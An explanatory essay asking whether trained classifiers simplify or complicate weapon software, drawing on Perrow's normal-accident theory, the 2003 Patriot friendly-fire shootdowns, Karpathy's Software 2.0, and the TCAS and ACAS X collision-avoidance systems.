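# Whether learned components reduce or add complexity in weapon software

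## Hand-written rules, trained functions and Perrow's idea of complexity

Weapon software turns sensor readings into information that a crew or the weapon itself can act on. In air defence, much of that work is track classification, which means deciding whether an object on radar is an aircraft, a ballistic missile, an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on a radar's emissions to attack it) or something else. Programmers have long done this with a rule set, a list of hand-written if-then conditions and thresholds that determine the output. The alternative is a learned component, a part of a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote.

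Engineers disagree about whether replacing hand-written rules with a trained function makes a weapon system simpler or more complex. A rule set that began as a few readable lines can grow to hundreds as programmers add exceptions, and a single trained function might replace them all. But nobody can read a large trained function the way they can read a rule. Engineers may therefore call the result simpler if they count lines of code, or more complex if they try to predict its behaviour. Both judgements leave out the rest of the system.

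### One track, from echo to engagement

A radar sends out pulses and measures an object's distance from the delay of the echo and its bearing from the direction of the beam. A single echo could come from a bird, rain or interference, so the tracking software predicts where a real object would be at the next sweep and looks for a new echo there. When several echoes fit, the software opens a track, which is a running estimate of the object's position, speed and heading.

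Classification starts from those numbers. The system also sends an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a radio message that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer with a valid code. A valid answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because a friendly transponder may be broken, switched off or set to the wrong code. In the simplified system described here, the classifier takes the answer as another input.

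The next step is the decision to engage. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes this step in Patriot, the US Army air-defence system on which Hawley, an engineering psychologist, worked for more than 35 years. The crew adds outside information, applies the rules of engagement and decides whether to fire. In semi-automatic mode the system holds fire until an operator authorises the shot, so a wrong label misleads a person who can still refuse. In automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it, so a wrong label starts a launch that someone has to notice and halt.

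### The classifier as a rule set

Suppose the classifier has only two labels to choose from, and a programmer writes this rule. Call the track an anti-radiation missile if all four conditions hold, and an aircraft otherwise:

- its speed is above 300 metres a second
- its altitude is below 15,000 metres
- its path slopes downward by more than 20 degrees
- it has given no valid IFF reply

The numbers are invented, and a real rule set would be far longer. But the example shows the main advantage of hand-written rules, which is that anyone can read them. A reader can see, for instance, that a valid IFF reply blocks the missile label whatever the other three values are.

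It also has the typical weakness of failing in unusual cases. A friendly jet that dives towards its base with a failed transponder can meet all four conditions. Hawley calls Patriot's engagement algorithms "brittle", meaning that they can't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations, and in 2003 a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado jet that the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile. The obvious way to fix the invented rule is to add an exception, perhaps for tracks that began over friendly territory. But an enemy aircraft might release a missile there, so the programmer has to add a further exception and check each new line against all the old ones.

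### The same job for a trained function

Training replaces the programmer's choice of limits with a search. Engineers collect many tracks whose true identity they know and label each one. The function starts with arbitrary weights, the numbers that set how much each input counts. A training program runs a labelled track through the function, compares the output with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times over the whole collection. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) explains that the aim is a statistical model that gives useful output on new data.

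A very small function of this kind might look as follows, with weights as invented as the limits above:

z = −7 + v + 1.5d − 0.1h − 5r

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here v is speed in hundreds of metres a second, d is the descent angle in tens of degrees, h is altitude in kilometres, and r is 1 for a valid IFF reply and 0 for none. The second line squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means "more like the missiles in the training data". Engineers then choose a threshold, the score above which the software applies the missile label. Four tracks without a valid IFF reply show how the two classifiers differ:

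| True object | Speed (m/s) | Altitude (km) | Descent | Rule set's label | Trained function's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast missile | 620 | 9 | 35° | missile | 0.97 |
| Slow missile | 290 | 3 | 40° | aircraft | 0.83 |
| Jet in a shallow dive | 310 | 6 | 22° | missile | 0.23 |
| Jet in a steep dive | 330 | 4 | 38° | missile | 0.83 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the trained function gets three of the four tracks right and the rule set gets one. The comparison is unfair to the rule set because most of these tracks are close to its limits, where a hard cut-off does worst. The function weighs the inputs together, so a steep descent can make up for a speed slightly under 300.

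Lowering the threshold catches more missiles but mislabels more jets. At 0.9, the software doesn't label the steeply diving jet a missile, but it misses the slow missile. At 0.2, it catches both missiles but also labels both jets as missiles. No threshold can separate the slow missile from the steeply diving jet, because they have the same score. Separating them would take different weights, another kind of function or another input. Training also can't settle how many friendly aircraft it is acceptable to endanger for each missile caught. Somebody has to decide that, just as somebody chose 300 metres a second for the rule.

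Replacing the four-condition rule with a trained function also removes the guarantee that a track with a valid friendly IFF reply will never be labelled a missile. If the fast missile's track is given such a reply, its score falls to 0.19. The software would still label it a missile if a nervous commander had set the threshold at 0.15. Engineers can restore the guarantee by adding a written check around the function, but they then have a short rule set again.

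In practice, learned components are often neural networks, which feed the results of many such sums into further sums and may have millions of weights. UNIDIR noted in 2016 that even the people who run such a network do not fully understand the logic it has learned.

Everything on either side of the classifier stays in place and works as before: the radar, the tracker, the IFF equipment, the crew's displays, the two firing modes and the launchers. A label still passes from one component to the next.

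### Perrow's terms

Whether a learned component makes the system more complex depends on what "complex" means. Accident researchers often use the meaning given by the sociologist Charles Perrow, who published *Normal Accidents* in 1984. His later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, lists weapon systems among the technologies his theory covers, and mentions missile defences and software failures as newer candidates.

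**Interactive complexity** is the potential for parts of a system to affect one another in unplanned ways. Perrow calls it "a characteristic of a system, not of a part or an operator" in the opening of *Normal Accidents*, in a passage reprinted in Collins's *Charles Perrow’s Normal Accidents*. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) describe the events these interactions lead to as "either not visible or not immediately comprehensible". Perrow's own language is if anything stronger. He writes that when such interactions cause an accident in complex industrial, space and military systems, they are generally "incomprehensible for some critical period of time".

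Perrow's example of a tanker on the Mississippi, extracted in *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), illustrates this. The ship grazed a submerged wreck, and the gash happened to open where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, and ran through the fitting around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The designers had not meant to connect the cargo to the engines. The crew could not see that the two were now connected, and they fought the fire with water, which spread the oil.

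Perrow judges complexity by how the parts of a system interact, not by the system's size or sophistication. Interactions are linear when they follow an expected and visible sequence. Perrow counts universities as complex systems and the production of fighter aircraft as mostly linear, but warns against sorting whole systems into two bins because "systems are not linear or complex, strictly speaking, only their interactions are". Even in the most complex systems, most interactions are linear.

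**Tight coupling** means that "there is no slack or buffer or give between two ...", as Perrow puts it in a passage quoted by UNIDIR, so a disturbance in one part reaches others before anyone can step in. Perrow's encyclopedia entry gives a dam as an example. Its failures are easy to understand, so it has little interactive complexity, but nobody can isolate a failed part from the rest. A university has many unexpected interactions but is loosely coupled, because there is time to find a substitute teacher or withdraw a bad decision. Air defence can be very tightly coupled. According to Hawley, the details of engaging a ballistic missile are too complex, and the time too short, for people to take a direct part.

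Perrow also divides accidents into two types. In a **component failure accident**, one or perhaps two parts fail, and an analyst could have foreseen what followed. SINTEF's *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations* tentatively suggests that a train collision at Åsta in Norway was of this type. Railway staff knew that trains sometimes passed a stop signal and what that could lead to on a single track without automatic braking.

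A **system accident** comes from the unforeseen interaction of several failures. Perrow's model case is Three Mile Island, which Downer (2010) describes in *Anatomy of a Disaster*. Moisture from a blocked filter tripped the valves controlling the flow of cold water to the cooling system. The backup valves were closed, but a tag hanging from a switch hid the light that indicated this. Then a relief valve malfunctioned, while its indicator light suggested that it had worked. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and more than half the core melted. Perrow counts four failures, any of which the plant would have handled easily if it had occurred alone.

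System accidents are rare, but Perrow calls them "normal" on the grounds that a system with enough interactive complexity and tight coupling will eventually have one. The category is also narrower than its reputation suggests. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow denies that either Chernobyl or the *Challenger* shuttle disaster was a system accident and attributes both to large, avoidable mistakes. UNIDIR, however, cites Chernobyl and the loss of two space shuttles while arguing that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems.

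### Two meanings of "interaction"

Perrow's interactions are between parts, and typically between failures of parts. Suppose a jet's transponder fails on the same day that an air-defence battery loses its data link to a neighbouring unit. Either fault alone would usually be a nuisance, but together they remove both sources of information that could have corrected the battery if it mislabelled the jet.

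Software testers use the word "interaction" in a different sense. For them, an input interaction is a combination of input values that triggers a fault no single value would trigger. If the programmer of the invented rule set had typed 2 degrees instead of 20, the error would show only when a track was fast, low, in a gentle descent and sent no valid IFF reply. It could show even if every other part of the system was working correctly.

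The two kinds of complexity are easy to confuse because the number of cases multiplies in both. Ten test values for each of the three measurements, and two for the IFF reply, make 2,000 combinations, which a computer can run through in moments. A system of 100 parts has 100 possible single failures but 161,700 possible sets of three, and SINTEF gives this growth as one reason why system accidents are so hard to anticipate. With Perrow's kind, people may also not know which things can interact, and no amount of computing removes that difficulty. A tester knows the classifier's inputs, but nobody had a list that paired the tanker's cargo with its engine room.

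Accidents can happen without a failed part because, as Dulac and colleagues point out, working components can interact unsafely. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies this argument to AI, arguing that a model's test scores describe one component, while accidents can happen even when every component performs to specification. A new classifier might therefore remove an old rule set's input interactions, or add new ones, without changing any link between radar, crew and launcher. It might also change those links, for instance if operators can no longer work out why a label appeared. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) treats such changes as the general rule, and argues that giving AI components a broader role makes a system harder to understand and normal accidents more likely.

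Some engineers argue that replacing a complicated set of hand-written rules with one trained function can simplify a system. Critics answer that such a function can be checked mainly by statistical testing, which cannot rule out rare failures. A view that draws on Perrow locates complexity in how a system's parts are arranged, not in what any one part consists of.

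## What failed when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A US Air Force F-16 also fired on a Patriot battery. In both shootdowns, Patriot had labelled a track as an enemy missile, so the incidents are useful for examining what a better classifier could have changed.

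A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where two soldiers work. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. The US Army had sent the batteries to Iraq and its neighbours to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, they had no assigned role against aircraft, though they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles.

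### The Tornado, 22 March

The main public account is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March (still 22 March in London), a Patriot missile hit the jet at 17,938 feet (about 5,500 metres), just after it had begun to descend, and killed both men on board.

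The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. Their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The battery sent an IFF query and got no answer. The crew then fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

Patriot's computer classified a Tornado descending to land as an anti-radiation missile because the aircraft met its criteria for one. These covered an object's flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board called the criteria "very broad" and thought that they should have been much tighter and should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

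The Tornado didn't reply because its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Ground crew had checked Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, before the engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly tested departing aircraft had logged no problem. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the jet had replied to any query during the mission. It concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the jet's misidentification as a missile and the launch.

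Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but the battery hadn't loaded the Mode 1 codes. They might not have helped, because a power failure could have disabled both modes. The battery's communications suite was still on its way from the United States, so it reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT thesis on the accident, points out that the missing data link would normally have supplied IFF codes as well as a wider picture of the airspace. Without it, the battery relied on Mode 4 alone to identify friendly aircraft.

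The crew had about one minute to decide according to the Ministry of Defence, but less than ten seconds according to Hawley (2007) in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. McCarthy judges that the borrowed radio would have been too slow for the crew to check with headquarters. The board thought that even without a check, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited.

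The American and British findings differ in emphasis. US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed eight contributory factors, and Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause.

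### The F-16, 24 March

In the next incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an F-16 flying about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an AGM-88 anti-radiation missile, which damaged the battery's radar. Nobody was hurt, Fox News reported, citing Central Command.

The Patriot crew may not have been at their screens, since Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that they had left the system on automatic while they took cover. It also reports that the radar wrongly identified the jet as an enemy. The Defense Science Board says the battery had been mistaken for an enemy missile site. So each side seems to have misidentified the other, and only the misidentification of the jet could have come from Patriot's software.

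### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a "second look" before any launch. According to Hawley, batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so the system could pick a target but couldn't fire until somebody returned the launchers to ready.

On 2 April a false ballistic missile track appeared, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director at the battalion's command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode. The system fired as soon as the first launcher was ready.

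The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the target and destroys it by collision. There was no ballistic missile to hit, so when the seeker searched the area where one should have been, it found Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18, which was returning to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*.

In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Postol describes how interference between two Patriot radars might have produced a track that looked like a missile. If two nearby radars working in the same mode follow the same aircraft, one can pick up an echo of the other's pulse and treat it as its own. In Postol's example, the stray echo arrives 0.1 milliseconds late. Radio waves travel 30 kilometres in that time, and the radar halves the distance because it assumes a round trip, so it places a second object about 15 kilometres beyond the real aircraft.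 This false object also appears higher than the aircraft because it is farther along the same upward line of sight. Postol argues that, for some aircraft altitudes and distances between radars, it would have the height, speed and rate of descent of a ballistic missile.

According to Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command post, which marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that it was itself the target. Each report made the others more convincing, and the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary didn't mention a false radar target, or ghost, or explain why anyone had mistaken the jet for a missile, which would fly much faster.

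These accounts may be compatible. Postol's theory requires two radars to be following the same aircraft, and two batteries did report a missile. If the theory is right, the second radar may have helped create the false threat that it seemed to confirm.

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), by a Dallas television reporter who had travelled with the battalion earlier in the war, gives more detail from unnamed Army sources. The screens showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery itself. The crew could have pressed a tab to check whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone did. About 100 miles to the south, another battery's crew saw the symbol for the pair's second F/A-18 change to that of a missile. They had more time, examined the flight data and held fire despite an order to launch.

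The two batteries' different outcomes suggest that crews could sometimes spot the mistake in the data. But if the ghost also had a missile's speed, the first crew's check might have reassured them. This is hard to settle now because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working.

Riggs had seen false tracks on the battalion's screens in Kuwait before the invasion, and he quotes an internal Army report about a battery in Jordan with the same problem. *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an Army information paper, confirms that units in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan did not tell one another about such anomalies. Riggs's sources say that on the day after the shootdown, the battery's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The crew had authority to fire but did not, because they no longer trusted the system. They later believed the tracks were friendly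 aircraft.

The Air Force then barred the Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. They fired no more missiles during the war.

### The Defense Science Board's three shortfalls

The Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's performance in 2003 and 2004. It judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did any damage. The board warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents, but it identified three shortfalls.

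One failure was in Mode 4 IFF (identification friend or foe), which "performed very poorly". Exercises had shown this many times, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. According to an Army briefing described by Government Executive, one reason for the failures was that transponders became overloaded when too many systems queried aircraft at once, as had happened in earlier tests. Adding more air-defence units could therefore make IFF less reliable for all of them.

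Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and AWACS radar aircraft also lacked a shared picture of the airspace. Planners tended to assume that these systems exchanged data and matched up their tracks, but the board found that the links and software to do so were "simply not there", so a Patriot battery could be operating largely on its own.

Finally, Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software were poorly suited to this war. Its designers had expected heavy missile attacks, which call for a largely automatic response. Some speed was still necessary in 2003, because a battery had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage a short-range Iraqi missile, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*. But Patriot made only nine such engagements in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The board put the ratio at 4,000 friendly flights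 for every enemy missile. With 60 Patriot fire units in the region, it estimated that batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft.

A rare error can spoil a weapon's record. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, but US Patriot units made only 11 engagements in the whole war, by Hawley's count, so 18 per cent were against friendly aircraft. To bring that share down to 1 per cent with the same number of enemy missiles, the system could shoot down only one friendly aircraft per 450,000 sorties or so. Showing that any classifier was that good would take a great deal of testing.

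The board recommended giving operators more control over what a battery did, supported by new software, displays and training. It also called for a proper repair of Mode 4 and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

### What the Army already knew

Patriot had been aiming at friendly aircraft in tests for about a decade. CBS News quotes a 1996 Pentagon report that found "very high 'fratricide' levels" in the early 1990s, and lists further problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. Hawley, who led an Army study of the shootdowns, confirms that the engagement software had misclassified tracks in operational tests. Software upgrades did not fully correct the fault, and the crews' training did not include warnings about it.

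Part of the problem came from Patriot's origins. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a US defence against nuclear missiles from the early 1970s. Safeguard was built to intercept warheads at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar would be a target, while Patriot works at lower altitudes, in far more crowded airspace.

After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, its units adopted a culture of "trusting the system without question", a phrase Hawley takes from the Army's classified inquiries. Training consisted largely of drills, and inexperienced soldiers filled key posts. The Army assumed that operators would catch the classification errors it knew about, but never tested whether they could.

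Developers looked for technical fixes. Hawley mentions more use of artificial intelligence and of non-cooperative target recognition, which identifies an aircraft from its radar return without any reply from it. The system of equipment and crew together still wasn't reliable enough, especially in classifying and identifying tracks. "Artificial intelligence" then covered hand-written rules too, and Postol uses the term for the software Patriot already had in 2003, so this isn't direct evidence against learned components. It does show that developers hoped to fix classification with cleverer software before the current generation of neural networks.

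In 2006 the Army tested a large software upgrade called PDB-6, which addressed many of the problems from Iraq, together with a new battalion-level centre for controlling fire. Simulated friendly-fire incidents, and the conditions that lead to them, were "still all-too-frequent", Hawley reports. Batteries lost tracks or matched them wrongly, and network links failed. The soldiers had not been trained well enough, so the test can't isolate the effect of the software. In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar incidents still happened in tests of later upgrades, especially when events departed from the script.

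### Would a better classifier have helped?

The British board listed the first eight factors below for the Tornado incident. The others come from the accounts of the F/A-18 and F-16 incidents. The answers in the last column apply if engineers replace only the classifier.

| Contributing factor | Incident | Would a better classifier have removed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Very broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles | Tornado | Yes, if somebody had also fitted it to the threat in Iraq |
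| Transponder fault with no cockpit warning | Tornado | No, though it might have given less weight to the missing reply |
| Missing Mode 1 codes | Tornado | No |
| No direct link to headquarters | Tornado | No |
| Rules of engagement that let crews fire on the label | Tornado | No |
| Training to fire early and trust the system | Tornado | No |
| Flight route that ignored the Patriot batteries | Tornado | No |
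| Misleading instructions on flying without IFF | Tornado | No |
| False ballistic missile track | F/A-18 | Perhaps, if it could recognise the effects of interference |
| "Ready" order to a battery in automatic mode | F/A-18 | No |
| Seeker that locked on to the wrong object | F/A-18 | No |
| No shared warnings about false tracks | F/A-18 | No |
| Battery on automatic while its crew took cover | F-16 | No |
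| Patriot's identification of the jet as hostile | F-16 | Perhaps |
| Mistaking the battery for an enemy site | F-16 | No |

This incident is a strong case for better classification, even though classification accounts for few of the rows in the table. Removing just one cause can often prevent an accident that has many. If Patriot had labelled the Tornado correctly, both men would probably have lived, even with a broken transponder and no link to headquarters. Other changes could also have saved them, such as a working transponder, a different route home or a short delay before firing. If only the classifier had been fixed, the next wrong label would have reached a crew who were just as isolated and just as ready to trust it.

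Operators might even have put more trust in a classifier that made fewer errors. Hawley notes that long periods of successful operation make operators complacent and less likely to check, and fewer errors would make those periods longer.

The F/A-18 is a harder case. If a ghost had the height, speed and descent of a ballistic missile, a trained function that used only those measurements would also classify it as a missile. It would need further input, such as the positions and timing of nearby radars, and examples of ghosts to learn from. Those examples would have been hard to collect. The battalion's recorders weren't working, and Riggs heard a trainer from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, say that the company could not get the system to reproduce the ghosts for practice.

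Some evidence suggests that better software could have helped. The crew who held fire on the second F/A-18 found something in the flight data that made them doubt the label, and software might have found it faster. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester until 2001, questioned whether Patriot's software was using its radar data properly. If it wasn't, a better classifier could have done more with the same equipment. But it would have had to handle more than one kind of error. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), which blames the way the military buys software, notes that ghost tracks played no part in the Tornado and F-16 incidents.

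No published finding identifies tangled code as a cause. The British board explained in one sentence that the criteria were wrong because they covered too many missiles. The Defense Science Board criticised Patriot's software for not suiting the conditions of the war, but its full report is classified and may contain more about the code. On the public evidence, the rules that misclassified the Tornado were simple enough to understand but wrong for the place where the Army used them.

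### How broad is too broad?

Tightening the missile criteria did not require a new kind of software, because Patriot crews entered settings through tables on their screens. McCarthy argues that the battery could have narrowed the criteria there if headquarters had told it to, even over the borrowed radio. Few people seem to have been ready to do this. The Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* describes general knowledge of these settings and their effect on an air battle as "minimal".

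Narrower criteria also carry a risk, since a battery that ignores a real anti-radiation missile may lose its radar and its crew. McCarthy warns against making them too narrow. In hindsight the risk in Iraq looks small, though nobody could be sure in advance that Iraq would fire no such missiles. Central Command's list of the weapons Iraq had fired at coalition forces and Kuwait, published by Arms Control Today soon after the fighting, includes ballistic missiles, rockets and one cruise missile, but no anti-radiation missile.

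Engineers face the same choice with a trained classifier. If they had trained one on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, it could have been as broad as the rules it replaced. The proportion of missiles in the training data also matters. Suppose the small invented function in the previous section had learned from equal numbers of missiles and aircraft, and its scores were accurate probabilities for that mixture. Its score of 0.97 for the fast missile would then mean odds of about 35 to 1 that the object is a missile. In a sky with 4,000 friendly flights for every missile, the same evidence gives odds of 35 to 4,000, or roughly 115 to 1 that the object is a friendly aircraft.

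Even at those odds, firing might be right if failing to stop a missile is at least 115 times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. A commander who fires is in effect making that judgment. Patriot's worldwide criteria had in effect set such a ratio before the batteries reached Kuwait.

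## The case for replacing rules with a trained function

The Patriot rules that misclassified the Tornado seem to have been simple enough to follow, but engineers who favour learned components usually have in mind a rule set that has grown for decades until hardly anyone can follow it. They argue that a trained function doing the same job does not have that kind of complexity.

Programmers extend such a rule set one exception at a time, as with the diving jet in the invented missile classifier. Years later, the people who wrote the exceptions have moved on, and their successors hesitate to delete a line whose purpose they can't establish. The number of pairs of rules to check also grows faster than the number of rules, from 45 pairs for ten rules to 19,900 for 200.

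Training is supposed to replace a pile of interdependent patches with one function and one collection of examples. When the function gets a case wrong, engineers add labelled examples of that case and retrain the function on the whole collection, so there is no separate exception to maintain. The examples also preserve the cases that prompted each change, whereas a threshold alone doesn't show why someone chose it.

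### Karpathy's "Software 2.0"

Andrej Karpathy, then head of artificial intelligence at the carmaker Tesla, gave the argument its best-known form in *Software 2.0* (2017). Karpathy calls hand-written code Software 1.0. In Software 2.0, people specify the behaviour they want, usually through examples, and write only a rough skeleton of the program, such as the layout of a neural network. A search then finds the weights. Karpathy argues that for many real problems, collecting examples of the right behaviour is much easier than writing a procedure that produces it. By 2017, programs for image recognition, speech and the game of Go were being built this way.

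Several of the benefits Karpathy lists are kinds of simplicity. A typical network consists mostly of two operations, multiplying grids of numbers and replacing negative results with zero. Ordinary code uses a much wider variety of instructions, so a network's operations are easier to check and to build into a chip. A typical network also does the same amount of arithmetic for every input, so its running time and memory use are constant, and it is almost certain never to get stuck in an endless loop. That would be useful in a weapon that has only seconds to respond.

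Karpathy also argues that trained modules can "meld into an optimal whole". Engineers can connect two trained modules and train both at once to improve the final result. In an air-defence system, they could train the tracker and classifier together so that the tracker preserved whatever details of the echo helped the classifier. The classifier's labels might become more accurate, but the tracker would be harder to test by itself.

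Most of this simplicity is in how the program runs. Engineers can confirm that a chip multiplies correctly without learning whether the weights will lead it to label a diving jet a missile. Karpathy concedes that it is very hard to tell how a large network works, and expects many users to have to choose between a 90 per cent accurate model they understand and a 99 per cent accurate one they don't. Networks can also fail in unintuitive ways, or silently absorb biases from their training data. He also mentions adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to cause an error. An enemy facing an air defence system would have strong reason to look for them.

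Karpathy expects the approach to spread wherever repeated evaluation is "possible and cheap" and the procedure is hard to write by hand. Go fits this description, since a program can play millions of games and get the result of each one. Evaluation is much harder in wartime air defence. Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles in the whole 2003 campaign, and the battalion that shot down the F/A-18 had no working data recorder. Developers would have to evaluate most changes in simulation, and the results would be only as good as the simulator.

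### The rules inside TCAS

Aircraft collision avoidance is a good test of the argument because engineers have built the same safety function both ways and compared the results. The older version is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which all large passenger and cargo aircraft must carry. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, calculates each aircraft's distance from the delay of the reply, and reads its altitude from the reply itself. If another aircraft becomes a threat, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which tells the pilots how to control their vertical speed, such as "climb" or "descend", but never tells them to turn.

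The basic procedure is short. TCAS divides the distance between two aircraft by their closing speed to estimate the time left. For example, aircraft 6 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 24 seconds. If the time and the expected miss distance are both small, TCAS models a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot responds after five seconds. It selects the direction that gives more separation, and then the gentlest rate of climb or descent that gives enough.

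The details are much more complicated. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes many further rules and settings that compensate for sensor errors and differences in how pilots respond. Other rules determine when to strengthen, weaken or reverse an advisory and what to do about several aircraft at once. The three researchers worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which had helped develop TCAS and was by then designing its successor.

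TCAS supports the claims about forgotten reasons and interfering patches. In *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, a report to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010) wrote that TCAS contained "heuristic rules whose justification has been lost" and that a recent attempt to correct one part of the logic had run into "unanticipated ripples" in other parts. The logic exists as pseudocode, a structured description that manufacturers translate into working code. In *ACAS X*, Rosenkrans (2014) quotes Michael Castle, an engineer working for the FAA on TCAS's successor, as saying that only "a small set of people really understand the pseudocode".

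These witnesses were all working on a replacement, so they had reason to dwell on the old system's faults. Castle also called TCAS "fantastic", and according to the magazine Aerospace America, by 2017 no aircraft equipped with the current generation, TCAS II, had ever been in a collision in US airspace. A rule set can evidently be hard to understand and still work well. The most obvious everyday fault of TCAS was unnecessary alerts. Castle said that more than 80 per cent of its alerts concerned aircraft that were intentionally and safely separated.

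### The collision at Überlingen

On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried the latest version of TCAS, the Flight Safety Foundation reported. TCAS advised the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's to descend. But an air traffic controller had already told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they followed the controller. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

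TCAS could reverse some advisories, but its logic didn't allow the reversal needed in this case. In 2012 Kochenderfer and colleagues wrote that the collision would not have happened if TCAS had detected that one crew was not complying and switched the Boeing's advisory from "descend" to "climb". They attribute the weakness to TCAS predicting only one future, in which pilots respond as the designers assumed.

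Programmers corrected the rule, but slowly. Aerospace America says it took nearly 15 years to prove the relatively minor change safe and get it approved. That may overstate the delay, since the news service FlightGlobal reports that version 7.1, which contains the correction, became compulsory in Europe in 2015. Even so, 13 years is a long time to fix a known fault that had contributed to 71 deaths.

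Regulators would test any change to such a system at length, so it is hard to say how much of the delay came from tangled rules. Neal Suchy, the FAA's manager for the successor, told the magazine that with enough code, programmers could make TCAS account for anything the new system does, but he called this "a dangerous game in terms of software development". On this view, hand-written rules could express the right behaviour, but would take more work and carry a greater risk of mistakes.

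### Costs in place of rules

The successor is ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X). Its designers write a model of how aircraft and pilots behave and a list of penalties, and a computer works out the best advisory for every situation in the model, so nobody writes rules for when to climb. The result isn't strictly a learned component, because the computer solves for it instead of fitting it to labelled examples, but it tests the claim that optimising a whole problem at once can replace many exceptions.

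The model is a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of decisions under uncertainty. Each possible situation is a **state**. In the airliner version, a state consists of the height difference between the aircraft, their two vertical speeds, the time until they lose horizontal separation and the current advisory. Covering the problem adequately may take as many as 10 million states. For each state and each possible advisory, the model gives the probability of every possible next state. These probabilities account for pilots who respond late.

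ACAS X assigns a large penalty to a near collision and a small one to an advisory, with extra penalties for reversing or strengthening an advisory. In Castle's example, a near collision counts as 1 and an alert as 0.01, so up to 100 alerts are worth accepting to prevent one near collision. Patriot's missile criteria implied a similar ratio between missed missiles and downed friendly aircraft, but the designers of ACAS X have to write theirs down, so other people can dispute it.

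The computer then uses **dynamic programming**, which works backwards from the moment of possible collision. Its central formula is

V(s, t) = min over a of [ c(a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′, t − 1) ]

Here V(s, t) is the lowest expected cost from state s with t time steps left, c(a) is the cost of advisory a, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the advisory leads to state s′. The sum covers all possible next states.

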